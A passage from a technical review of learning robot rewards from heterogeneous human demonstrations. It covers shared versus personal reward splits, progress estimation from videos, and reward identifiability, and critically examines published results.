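The personal rewards were less accurate. For the pendulum, their average correlation with the true strategy rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.64 when AIRL learned from each strategy separately. The evidence for that difference is modest (one-sided p = 0.043). Sixteen of the 20 personal rewards were highest for trajectories of their own strategy, far more than expected by chance. One personal reward favoured leaning left and another leaning right, while the shared reward peaked near upright.

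The simulated demonstrators make this an easy test of MSRD's main assumption. To get varied strategies, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the task reward plus a weighted bonus for behaving differently from the other strategies, which is the same sum that MSRD assumes. The correlations therefore show that MSRD can recover such a split when it exists, but not that people's rewards have this form.

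Ten students guided a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls. Each student used three strokes (push, slice and topspin) on both the forehand and the backhand, with three recordings of each combination. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%.

There is no true reward to compare the learned one with here, so Chen and colleagues edited nine successful recordings to make the ball miss. The average shared reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28, and the reported test statistic implies that it fell in all nine cases. The shared reward had therefore captured something about returning the ball.

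The study provides little evidence about personal style, because Chen and colleagues told the students which stroke to play and kept only recordings that closely resembled it. All ten students contributed to all three personal rewards, so MSRD had no term for one student's habits, such as a consistently longer backswing.

### What the sum assumes

Chen and colleagues defend the sum by noting that engineers often build rewards this way. The standard reward for the hopper, for example, adds a forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for large actions. Earlier work on learning preferences across several tasks also added a preference to a task reward, but assumed the learner already knew the task reward. A sum is also easy to inspect, since an engineer can plot each part separately.

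These reasons make the sum convenient, but the formula by itself rules out almost nothing. For any set of individual rewards, any function can serve as R₀, with the remainders as the personal rewards. The substantive assumption is that the R₀ with the lowest penalty is the task. The tapping example shows how this assumption can fail even when the learner knows every individual reward exactly.

The sum also does not guarantee that the task comes first. Suppose R₀ gives −5 for spilling a drink and one person's personal reward is 1 for each second saved. A shortcut that spills the drink but saves six seconds then has a total of +1, although that person may regard a spill as unacceptable at any speed. The penalty on personal rewards makes large ones less likely but does not limit them. Chen and colleagues observed that the shared reward for the pendulum was larger than the personal ones. They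 took this as confirmation that the demonstrators had put the task first, but the penalty pushes towards that result whether or not they had.

People can also differ in ways that are not preferences, such as impatience or lack of skill. MSRD has to represent these differences as rewards, so it treats the impatience that Yao and colleagues study as a liking for early rewards, and a beginner's fumbled grips as something the beginner wants. If all the demonstrators fumble, the shared reward R₀ will include the fumbling. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding a personal term to the task reward might be a reasonable way to model imperfect performance, but leave this for future work.

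### Reusing strategies for new people

MSRD trains on all the demonstrations at once, so a new person's recording means training again. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, removed both this restriction and the need for labels. Their method, Dynamic Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (DMSRD), receives demonstrations one at a time and tries to explain each new one with the policies it already has:

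1. Choose random weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1, and run a policy whose action in each state is the weighted average of the existing policies' actions.
2. Measure how far the states it visits differ from those in the demonstration, and repeat with other weights.
3. If the best mixture is close enough, store its weights and stop searching.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy and reward on the demonstration with AIRL. Keep them as a new strategy only if they match the demonstration better than the mixture does.
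5. Update the shared reward and the strategy rewards.

Averaging actions, like pooling demonstrations, can combine two safe routes around an obstacle into one that hits it. DMSRD mostly avoids this by running each mixture and comparing the result with the demonstration before accepting it, since a mixture that collides will not resemble a demonstration that went around the obstacle.

The stored weights also help to train the strategy rewards, through a term called between-class discrimination. Write Sⱼ(τ) for the total that strategy j's personal reward gives to trajectory τ. If demonstration τ has weight w on strategy j, and τ* is the demonstration from which strategy j came, the term pushes towards

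exp(Sⱼ(τ)) = w × exp(Sⱼ(τ*)).

With a weight of 0.25, for instance, Sⱼ should be lower for τ than for τ* by ln 4, or about 1.4. With a weight of zero, it should be as low as possible. The justification is that, under the maximum-entropy rule, a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(S). Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay assume that a trajectory with a weight of 0.25 on strategy j is a quarter as probable as τ* under that strategy, but nothing guarantees this, because w is a proportion in an average of actions.

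They used 100 pendulum demonstrations to test whether the list of strategies stays short. DMSRD found five strategies in one trial and nine in the other, and their figure of seven is the average. The first five demonstrations came from five base policies, and the other 95 came from random mixtures of those policies. The ideal answer was therefore five, and the demonstrations suited a method that explains behaviour by mixing policies. Demonstrations from a hundred real people might require many more strategies.

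*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) extended the work under the name FLAIR. The procedure and the main pendulum results are nearly the same in both papers, so they do not confirm each other independently. With 100 demonstrations constructed in the same way, FLAIR found 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for landing a spacecraft and 6 for a two-legged walker. Even in this favourable setting, it sometimes used more than three times as many strategies as necessary.

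With ten simulated demonstrations per task, FLAIR's shared reward correlated with the true task reward at 0.95 for the pendulum, 0.61 for the spacecraft and 0.58 for the walker. MSRD's correlations were about 0.92 for the pendulum (calculated from the reported significance test), 0.59 for the spacecraft and 0.40 for the walker. MSRD's near-perfect correlation in the first study therefore did not hold on harder tasks, and FLAIR's lead was clear only for the walker.

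In FLAIR's own comparison on the pendulum, between-class discrimination improved the separation of the strategies. With this term, the mixture weights implied by the strategy rewards almost matched the stored ones, with a cosine distance of 0.03 instead of 0.43, and the policies performed the task better. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay credit the term with making the shared reward more accurate, but the comparison does not support this. The shared reward's correlation was 0.953 when the term was included and 0.954 when it was left out.

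Because they reuse policies, FLAIR's mixtures needed 77% fewer practice runs than AIRL to match a demonstration equally well. This figure excludes three of AIRL's ten policies, which never matched the demonstrations as well as FLAIR's mixtures did.

In a study with a real robot, one person first demonstrated a push, a slice, a topspin stroke and a lob. Another 28 people learned all four strokes and then recorded five repeats of the one they preferred. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues prepared 20 mixtures of the four policies and selected the closest and the most distant for each person. They also trained a new policy on each person's own recordings, with a budget of 20 practice runs. The participants then watched the robot and rated it:

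| Policy | Performing the task (16–80) | Matching the person's style (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Most distant mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained on the person's recordings | 56.6 | 90.0 |

People noticed which mixture suited them. The smaller advantage in style over the newly trained policy has a p-value of 0.032, and the reported statistic matches a one-sided test. Everyone had just practised the robot's four strokes, so the strokes they preferred were also likely to be ones the robot could produce.

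The study tested only policy reuse. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues trained the four policies by behaviour cloning followed by corrections towards the recorded path, without learning a shared or personal reward. They also tried AIRL for each person, but it produced no usable policy within 20 practice runs.

FLAIR's results also depend on the order in which people demonstrate. If the first few demonstrators are too similar, FLAIR begins with a biased shared reward and a narrow set of policies. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues suggest collecting varied demonstrations before deployment.

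### Splitting the policy as well

All of these methods let a robot or a simulated agent practise during training, which is impossible in some settings, such as planning routes for a Mars rover. Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues developed a version that learns from recordings alone, called *DROID* (Dual Reward and Policy Offline Inverse Distillation, 2023). It is unrelated to the robot dataset of the same name.

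DROID splits two quantities for each strategy:

Rᵢ = R₀ + Pᵢ and Qᵢ = Q₀ + Uᵢ.

As in the mixture models, Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total reward under strategy i after taking action a in state s. The policy takes the action with the highest Qᵢ. Separate penalties on Pᵢ and Uᵢ move what people have in common into R₀ and Q₀, so the learner can share what it learns across people, both about what to aim for and about how to act.

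The learner represents each reward as a bell curve instead of a single number so that it can include uncertainty. When the shared part R₀ and the personal part Pᵢ are added, their means add and so do their variances. If R₀ is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and Pᵢ is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, their sum is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty applies to the mean of Pᵢ and is averaged over recorded pairs, so the weights in the tapping example depend on how many pairs each person recorded. People who supply more data therefore have more influence on what counts as shared.

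Training pushes the total reward R(s, a) to be close to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where Q is the total Q, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount for later rewards. It does not link R₀ and Q₀ in this way, and in general no exact link is possible. Suppose goal A is worth 10 for the task and 0 personally, while goal B is worth 8 and 5. The best task reward is 10 and the best personal reward is 5, which add up to 15, but no goal is worth more than 13 in total. Q₀ is therefore a useful common starting point for the policies, but not necessarily the value of the shared task.

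To deal with the lack of practice, DROID also pulls the reward of actions that nobody took towards a neutral value and directly raises the reward of recorded actions.

The Mars data consist of routes that 37 NASA planners designed for the Curiosity rover on 154 Martian days. Nine features describe each route, including its roughness, steepness and the share of terrain the cameras could not see. Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues found significant differences in seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners, and one planner was in five of those seven. The planners also worked on different terrain, which may explain some of the differences.

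The researchers held out one day from each planner to test the methods on familiar people and new terrain, with only a few days of data per person. DROID's routes ended an average of 0.28 from the goal, compared with 2.76 for the next best method, and its whole routes also stayed closer to the planners'. But all planners aim for the goal, and their choice of an intermediate point reveals more about the individual. DROID's average error for that point was 6.41, compared with 6.08 for the best alternative, and the methods did not differ significantly. On the training days, DROID had been well ahead on this measure, at 4.59 against 7.58. The results support sharing a common aim across planners more than transferring personal preferences to new terrain.

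It is also unclear how the two penalties work together. When parts of the method were removed, the final distance was 7.3 without sharing between policies, 9.1 without sharing between rewards, and only 0.58 without either. (The column headings appear to be misplaced, so these figures assume the column order that matches DROID's main results.) Sharing only one of the two was far worse than sharing neither, which we would not expect if sharing simply pooled knowledge.

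In a simpler simulated task, balancing a pole on a cart, DROID's paths on held-out demonstrations were 29% closer to the demonstrators' than those of a version that split only the reward. DROID had no such advantage when the researchers discarded the policies and trained new ones from the learned rewards, so the gain on this task came from splitting Q.

### When the demonstrators are not experts

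In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) dropped the assumption that people perform the task almost perfectly. Their method, REPRESENT, aims to learn a shared reward that can produce better performance than any demonstrator's. It assumes that each person follows one strategy, so demonstrators' names can serve as strategy labels.

Its starting point is that adding random actions to a policy should make it worse. The learner can therefore create its own examples of better and worse performance:

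1. For each strategy, use a version of AIRL to learn a rough reward and a policy.
2. Run the policy with different amounts of noise η, and score each run with the rough reward.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

4. Fit a new shared reward and new personal rewards to the curves of all the strategies together.

The curve removes chance variation from the scores. With c = 80, k = −10, x₀ = 0.5 and y₀ = 20, the expected score is about 100 without noise, 60 at η = 0.5 and 20 at η = 1. A run at η = 0.5 that scored 75 therefore gets a target of 60. By comparing many such runs, the networks learn what separates better performance from worse, and reinforcement learning can then go further in the same direction than the demonstrators did.

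The final step minimises a weighted sum of three losses for each strategy i:

- The squared difference between σᵢ(η) and a run's total reward, Σ(R₀ + Pᵢ).
- The average size of the personal reward, ‖Pᵢ‖, as in MSRD.
- A between-class term adapted from FLAIR, which should make strategy i's reward lower for other strategies' demonstrations.

The published formula for the third loss does not match that purpose. It is the squared difference between exp(ΣRᵢ) for strategy i's own demonstration and the same quantity for another strategy's demonstration, so minimising it with a positive weight would make the two rewards equal. FLAIR's version multiplies one of the terms by the mixture weight, which is zero for a completely different strategy, but the new formula omits the mixture weight. Either the formula contains an error or the term does something other than what Xue and colleagues describe.

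Their main tests used two strategies on each of three simulated tasks. They again trained the demonstrators on a task reward plus a bonus for diversity. They stopped this training early so that the demonstrators would perform poorly. One task is the same hopper task as before. In the other two, a two-legged robot called a half-cheetah runs, and a cart balances two linked poles.

| | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Double pendulum |
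|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of MSRD's shared reward with the true one | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.30 |
| Correlation of REPRESENT's shared reward | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Demonstrators' average score | 1,393 | 1,208 | 1,040 |
| Policy trained on the shared reward | 1,692 | 3,540 | 9,351 |
| Policies trained on shared plus personal reward | 1,316 and 2,893 | 3,930 and 3,861 | 9,351 and 9,350 |

MSRD assumes that demonstrators are near-perfect, and its accuracy falls sharply when they aren't. Its negative correlation for the double pendulum is an average over five training runs whose results varied widely. REPRESENT's correlations hardly varied between runs, and all of its policies outperformed the demonstrators they learned from.

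The split also seems incomplete. If R₀ contained the whole task and the personal rewards contained only preferences, a policy trained on R₀ alone should score at least as high as the others. On the hopper, that policy scored 1,692, while the policy for the second strategy scored 2,893. The second strategy's personal reward probably contained information about moving forward, although an unlucky reinforcement learning run could also explain part of the gap.

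Removing the penalty on the personal rewards slightly raised the score of the hopper's shared-reward policy, to 1,785, and lowered the other two policies' scores. With two strategies and equal weights, an absolute penalty does not favor any particular split between their two rewards, so the penalty may have done little to define the task in these tests. Xue and colleagues do not report a numerical measure of how closely each policy kept to its demonstrator's style.

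In the only test with human recordings, the experimenters used a keyboard to make a simulated arm move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The shared-reward policy scored −106, compared with −123 and −174 for the two sets of demonstrations (higher is better). The policies that also included the personal rewards scored only 1 and 5 points higher than their demonstrators.

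Adding a third strategy to the half-cheetah task lowered the scores of all the earlier policies, even though more varied demonstrators should make the common task easier to recognise. The first strategy's policy fell from 3,930 to 2,279 and the shared-reward policy from 3,540 to 2,901, although both still outperformed the demonstrators.

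## Measuring progress in videos of people who differ in pace and order

Most of the reward learners described so far need to know which actions people took, and ordinary videos do not record them. A learner can instead estimate progress, which is how much of the task is done by each frame. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of moving a spoon, where progress rises from 0 at the start to 1 when the spoon reaches its goal. The reward for a movement is the increase in estimated progress. A robot can earn this reward without moving as the demonstrators did, but their habits can still affect the reward through the labels used to train the estimator.

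### Elapsed time as a label

The easiest progress label to compute for a frame is the share of the video that has passed, t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T is the video's length. Suppose one person spends the first 20 seconds of a 60-second video flattening a shirt, and another spends the first 120 seconds of a 200-second video doing the same. The shirt is equally flat at both moments, but the label is 33% in the first video and 60% in the second. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *SARM* that labels for a fully flattened shirt can range from 20% to 80%.

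A network trained with squared error on these two videos outputs 47% for the flat shirt if it cannot distinguish the videos. If it can, perhaps by the room, it may output 33% or 60%. If the estimate flips from 33% to 60%, the robot receives over a quarter of the total reward without touching the shirt. Pauses also earn reward, with ten idle seconds adding 17% in the first video and 5% in the second.

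People divide their time differently between stages, and the progress label t/T does not correct for this. It corrects only for total length, so playing both videos at the same overall speed would not change the labels. Rescaling action rates, which helps policies, does not change them either.

### Matching similar moments

Alignment methods match moments that look alike, whenever they occur. One of them, temporal cycle-consistency, is the basis of a reward learner by Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*. Its input is a set of videos of successful demonstrations, without actions or demonstrators' identities. Training has four steps:

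1. An encoder turns every frame into a vector of 32 numbers.
2. For a frame in one video, calculate a match in another video. The match is the average of that video's vectors, each weighted in proportion to exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the chosen frame's vector.
3. Match back to the first video in the same way, and calculate the average frame number reached.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the squared difference between this number and the original one.

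If both videos are sampled at one frame per second, a good encoder matches second 20 of the first shirt video to about second 120 of the other, then matches that frame back to second 20. If the return match is second 26 instead, the penalty is 6² = 36.

The reward in state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where φ(s) is the encoder's vector, g is the average vector of all the videos' last frames, and κ is a scaling constant. Once the two shirts are flat, their vectors should be nearly the same distance from g, so they earn the same reward. Pace may still have an indirect effect. Because the penalty counts frames, the encoder gains more from spreading out a stage on which everyone lingers, and that stage may then earn more reward.

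Zakka and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that push three objects into a zone, using four different bodies with 1,000 demonstrations each. A long stick could sweep all the objects at once and took 48 steps on average, while a gripper often moved them one at a time and took 111. For each body, they learned a reward from the other three bodies' demonstrations and used it for reinforcement learning. The agents needed less practice than with other learned rewards. In another test, the method used videos of people pushing an object to teach a simulated robot arm, which learned faster than with an earlier method that needed hand-paired frames.

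These tests show that the reward can transfer between demonstrators with very different paces and routes, but they did not compare individual people. A single distance to the goal also gives little guidance midway through a long task. *GORDON* (2026) reports that XIRL solved only the early stages of some long tasks, such as opening a drawer.

### Labelling by stage

SARM (Stage-Aware Reward Modeling), the method of Chen, Yu and colleagues, uses human annotations to fix the labels at the boundaries between stages. Annotators mark where each stage starts and ends. The average share of video time that stage k takes, αₖ, becomes its share of the progress. A frame in stage k gets the label

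y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ,

where τ is the fraction of that stage's own duration that has passed.

For the two shirt videos, flattening has an average share of (33% + 60%)/2, or 47%, so the flat shirt gets the label 47% in both. Every video has equal weight in this average, however long it lasts. But if everyone in the group flattens slowly, flattening still gets a larger share of the reward. Progress also increases during a pause within a stage, because the label rises steadily with time between the boundaries.

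One network estimates the stage, and a second estimates progress within it. Both networks use the first frame and eight recent ones. Training also appends frames in reverse order, so the networks learn to predict drops in progress.

Chen, Yu and colleagues trained SARM on 200 finely annotated and 500 coarsely annotated recordings of T-shirt folding, leaving out a tenth for testing. They used it to sort 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It sorted 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, a method that uses elapsed-time labels. On the shorter task of unloading dishes, SARM scored 30 and ReWiND scored 28.

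They also used progress to weight demonstrations in behaviour cloning. A block of 25 actions, lasting 0.83 seconds, gets full weight if it adds more than one percentage point of progress and no weight if progress falls. Smaller gains get partial weight. The table shows successes in 12 attempts for policies trained on 200 hours of demonstrations, except where noted:

| Weighting | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
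|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| None, only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| SARM | 10 | 8 |

The difference between 8 and 3 would arise by chance about one time in ten, but SARM's advantage over unweighted training is clear.

This weighting favours fast people, even though SARM gives the flat shirt the same label for everyone. In the shirt example, flattening adds 1.9 points per block for the first person and 0.3 for the second, so only the first person's blocks get full weight. In the real data, the threshold corresponded to finishing in about 90 seconds, and only the fastest 5% of demonstrations were that quick. Favouring speed does not explain the whole benefit of the weighting, since the policy trained only on short demonstrations folded a crumpled shirt in just one of 12 attempts halfway through training and in none at the end.

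### Replacing average durations

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor, replaces task-specific stages with 21 actions that recur across tasks, such as picking, folding and wiping. But it returns to labels based on time. Its training target is the negative share of time remaining, −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1, so the flat shirt gets −0.67 in one video and −0.40 in the other. The team chose this target because it was easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. Knowing the current action helps the model predict progress but does not remove the conflict between the labels. The model was still useful. Over three rounds of practice with its rewards, a robot's success at cleaning a whiteboard rose from 10 to 18 of 20 attempts.

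Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, give each stage an equal share of progress instead:

P = (k + p) / K,

where k is the number of stages completed, p is progress within the current one, and K is the total. Someone who has finished six of nine stages and half of the seventh is at 6.5/9, or 72%. Annotators also mark clumsy stretches, during which progress rises more slowly, and failures, which return the current stage to zero. Dropping a screw halfway through the seventh stage therefore lowers progress to 6/9, or 67%.

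Giving each stage an equal share of the reward keeps the demonstrators' average pace from affecting the values at stage boundaries, but it makes the reward depend on how someone divides the task. If flattening is one of two stages, it gets 50% of the reward. In SARM's finer list of eight stages, it would get 12.5%, although it took 26% of the time.

With 15 annotated recordings of assembling a model airplane, Grana's average error (root mean square) was 0.31 of a stage, versus 0.50 for SARM2 and 0.75 for SARM. All three learned the same targets, so these errors measure how well each model learns Cao and colleagues' definition of progress rather than whether the definition is right. Cao and colleagues also used Grana to weight training data for two assembly tasks. Over two rounds of training, the resulting policies succeeded in 31 of 48 attempts, compared with 21 of 48 without weighting.

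*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a method that measures progress by distance instead of time. PRIME combines all recordings into one graph, in which each point is a recorded moment. Links join consecutive moments in a recording, as well as moments in different recordings if the robot's hand is in nearly the same position and the images look alike. A link's length depends on how far the hand and its fingers move. Progress is the reduction in the shortest distance through the graph to a successful end. Pauses get no reward, and moves in the wrong direction get a negative reward.

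They tested PRIME on recordings with many mistakes, using each method's progress estimates to decide how often to train on each block of actions. Success rates over 30 attempts were:

| Task | No progress estimate | Elapsed time | SARM | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer and putting an object in | 86.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Peg in hole | 33.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Peg in hole, harder version | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
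| Inserting a charger | 10.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

Elapsed-time labels did worse than no progress estimate on every task. If these labels are exact, equally long blocks of a recording all add the same progress, so the weighting can only favour short recordings and cannot identify mistakes within a recording. PRIME needs the position of the robot's hand, so it does not work on ordinary videos of people. It also favours short movements, and would give a lower score to someone who lifts an object extra high for safety.

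### Steps in a different order

*TaPeR* (Röfer, Stepanova and Valada, 2026) gives the example of assembling an electronic device. It does not matter whether the battery or the circuit board goes in first, but nobody can close the case until it holds both. If Ana installs the battery first and Ben installs the board first, Ana's video contains a moment with only the battery in place, which has no correct match in Ben's video.

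Temporal cycle-consistency may instead match the two acts of inserting a battery. Matching back from the second video then returns to the right frame, so the penalty is low even though Ana inserts the battery first and Ben inserts it second. But the reward depends on distance to the goal, and an encoder that gives each act one vector cannot place inserting the battery both farther from the goal than inserting the board, as Ana's order requires, and closer, as Ben's requires.

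Dynamic time warping, an older method, requires matches to move forward in both sequences, so it cannot match steps that occur in a different order in each. *Temporal Alignment Networks for Long-term Video* (2022) shows that the narration and pictures in instructional videos can also follow different orders.

Repeated steps cause a different problem. Suppose someone makes the same fold at second 30 and again at second 50, and the frames look identical. Matching either frame to another video and back gives both frames equal weight, so the predicted time is second 40 and the squared error is 10² = 100. The encoder can reduce this error only by finding some incidental difference between the two attempts. *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from the time between frames, also has difficulty with frequent back-and-forth motions. *Event2Reward* (2026) supplements time labels by training a model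 to recognise whether progress is rising, steady or falling over a short stretch.

An unnecessary step in one video may have no counterpart in the others, but cycle-consistency still computes a match for it. *REMAP* (2025) uses partial alignment, so redundant or prolonged segments do not disturb the matches between key steps.

Stage labels need a separate way to handle differences between people. Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded every recording that lacked the full sequence of stages, which removed this variation along with the people who showed it. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues keep recordings with missing stages if the starting situation already satisfies those stages. In their parcel task, a robot centres a parcel, flips it to expose the label, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. A parcel that is already centred starts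 with credit for the first stage. This gives four valid sequences, which include different stages but keep them in the same order.

Grana takes a list of stages in the user's preferred order, and the user can supply another valid order. But for any one list, Grana's training targets give no credit for later stages until the earlier ones are finished. If the list puts the battery first and Ben installs the board first, his progress stays at 0 until he adds the battery, then jumps to 2/3.

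A precedence graph records only which steps must come before others. TaPeR estimates the probability of each dependency from the relative positions of objects in a handful of demonstrations, then filters out the unlikely ones. Röfer and colleagues use the graph to generate valid step orders for a robot, but one could also use it to measure progress as the share of steps completed after their prerequisites. Ana and Ben would then both be at 1/3 after one step and 2/3 after two.

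A few demonstrations can make a preferred order look like a requirement. If 80% of people install the battery first, the chance that five people all use the same order is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or 33%. More recordings of the same five people will not help if each person keeps to one order. The dataset of Allshire and colleagues includes operator numbers and subtask labels for 1,552 hours of recordings, so a team could count how many people use each order instead of how many recordings show it.

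### A gesture that most people make

Under stage labels, a needless gesture within a stage still earns reward. Suppose the first person in the shirt example spends 20 seconds on flattening, the last 4 of them patting a shirt that is already flat. Under elapsed-time labels, the patting earns 4/60, or 6.7%, of the total reward. Under SARM's labels, it earns 4/20 of flattening's 47%, or 9.3%. With two equal stages, it earns 10% unless an annotator marks it as clumsy.

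People who skip the patting reduce its reward, because their videos label a flat, unpatted shirt as the end of the stage. Suppose seven people in ten pat the shirt, all for the same share of the stage, and the model can detect whether the patting has happened. With SARM's labels and squared error, the predicted progress for an unpatted shirt is the average of the two groups' labels, 0.7 × 37.3% + 0.3 × 46.7%, or 40.1%. Patting then raises progress by 6.5 points, 70% of the original 9.3. A squared penalty with equal weights left the same proportion of a habit in the shared reward.

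Making the gesture a separate stage is worse. Under SARM's rule, the team would discard the recordings of the three people who skip the gesture, because those recordings would lack a stage. Every remaining recording would then include the gesture, even though it is a habit of only seven people in ten.

Alignment also tends to preserve common gestures. Unlike a gesture that only one person makes, a gesture that most people make gives the encoder many matching moments across videos, just as a necessary step does. Partial alignment has the same limitation, because it can leave out only moments that have no match.

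PRIME can remove even a gesture that everyone makes, if the hand returns to its earlier position and the scene looks unchanged. The moment before the gesture in one recording then resembles the moment after it in another, so a link between them skips the gesture. If the gesture visibly changes the scene, for example by moving a box aside, PRIME can remove it only if the graph includes at least one recording in which someone completes the task without it.

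The same shortcut can skip a necessary action that leaves no visible trace, such as leaning over to find a block and then straightening up. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that each point in the graph could include earlier observations, which would distinguish a robot that has looked for the block from one that has not, but they leave this for future work.

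## When the shared intent can be identified

Comparing demonstrators cannot show whether something they all do is a convention or part of the task. Different divisions of the reward into shared and personal parts predict exactly the same behaviour, so the shared reward is not identifiable, and neither a better algorithm nor more recordings of the same people would help.

### Moving reward between the two parts

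In the methods that split rewards, demonstrator i's total reward is Rᵢ = R₀ + Pᵢ. Choose any function h of states and actions, add it to the shared reward and subtract it from every personal reward:

Rᵢ = (R₀ + h) + (Pᵢ − h).

The totals do not change, so everyone behaves as before. Recordings of n people can determine at most n totals, but the split has n + 1 unknown functions.

In the cup example, all ten people use the right hand. Suppose each acts as if this earned a reward of 2. The 2 could be part of the shared reward, which would make using the right hand part of the task. It could instead be part of all ten personal rewards, which would make using the right hand a convention. Penalizing personal rewards yields the first explanation even if the second is true.

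The size of a fitted reward doesn't distinguish a goal from a very common habit either. All 200 recordings end with the cup on the shelf, and in all 200 the person uses their right hand. If the feature list includes both, raising the reward for either one always improves the maximum-entropy fit, because every recording has both features. Using the right hand even gets a larger reward than the tap, which three people in ten skip.

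Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats data as sufficient for a purpose if all the rewards that fit them give the same result for that purpose. A robot that imitates one of the ten people needs only that person's total, so the choice of h does not affect it. A robot that follows R₀ alone may use either hand under one choice of h, but under the other it will accept a delay penalty of up to 2 to use its right hand.

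### Rewards that differ but lead to the same behaviour

Even one person's total reward is not unique. In potential-based shaping, a learner picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount for later rewards and Φ is zero once the task has ended. Along a trajectory, the potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the person does.

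For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 2 while the cup is in the hand and 0 otherwise:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cup | 0 | 1.8 |
| Put it on the shelf | 1 | −1 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | −2 |

The total for grasping the cup and putting it on the shelf is 0.9 under both the original reward (0.9 × 1) and the shaped one (1.8 − 0.9 × 1). This is the best plan under both rewards, but anyone who read the shaped reward as a list of motives would conclude that the person enjoys grasping cups and dislikes letting go of them.

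Shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, provided that the added reward depends on the state actually reached. A learner that stores one reward for each state and action loses this guarantee when the environment changes. If the cup becomes slippery and half of all grasps fail, the learner still assigns 1.8 to every attempt. Putting the cup on the shelf after the first successful grasp is then worth 2.5 in total, while repeatedly putting it back on the table and grasping it again is worth 6.2. The robot would never finish, although the same reward produced perfect behaviour with a dry cup.

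### Separating factors without labels

Latent codes have a similar problem. Suppose people's pace and the height to which they lift the cup vary independently, and both follow a standard bell curve. Call them z₁ and z₂. The combinations

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent and also follow standard bell curves. A model that uses u₁ and u₂ can reproduce the recordings exactly as well as one that uses pace and height. Its first code would run from slow and low to fast and high, and a user could not change the pace without changing something else.

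Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix all the factors together and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. A method therefore needs labels or assumptions about the model and the data to find the right factors, however much data it has.

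They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods meant to separate factors such as shape and position. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels. The experiments did not include demonstrations, though the theorem covers them.

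Separation can still be possible in practice despite the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have a structure that leads some models to the right factors. Demonstrations that take two different routes around an obstacle have such a structure, because they form separate groups instead of a continuous range. Demonstrators' names also help, because they show which differences stay constant within a person. Names do not help with the use of the right hand, because every demonstrator uses it.

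### Several people with one reward

Some ambiguity disappears if several people have exactly the same reward but act in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with one person who chooses better actions more often, in the way that the maximum-entropy methods assume. Write λ for how random the choices are and T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. Every reward that fits the policy π has the form

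r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v(s) is the total value of being in state s, and the sum runs over all next states. Any v is possible, so one number per state remains free. Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

If a second person has the same reward but a different discount factor, or acts in an environment where actions have different effects, their behaviour gives a second formula for r. Setting the two formulas equal gives equations for the unknown values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if the discount factors or environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward except for a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour.

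In a two-state example, a cup is on a table or on a shelf, and at each step a person either leaves it or moves it to the other place. Two people share a reward, and λ is 1. One has a discount factor of 0, so cares only about the current step, and the other has a discount factor of 0.5.

| Person | Moves the cup up from the table | Moves it down from the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0 | 27% | 27% |
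| Discount factor 0.5 | 50% | 12% |

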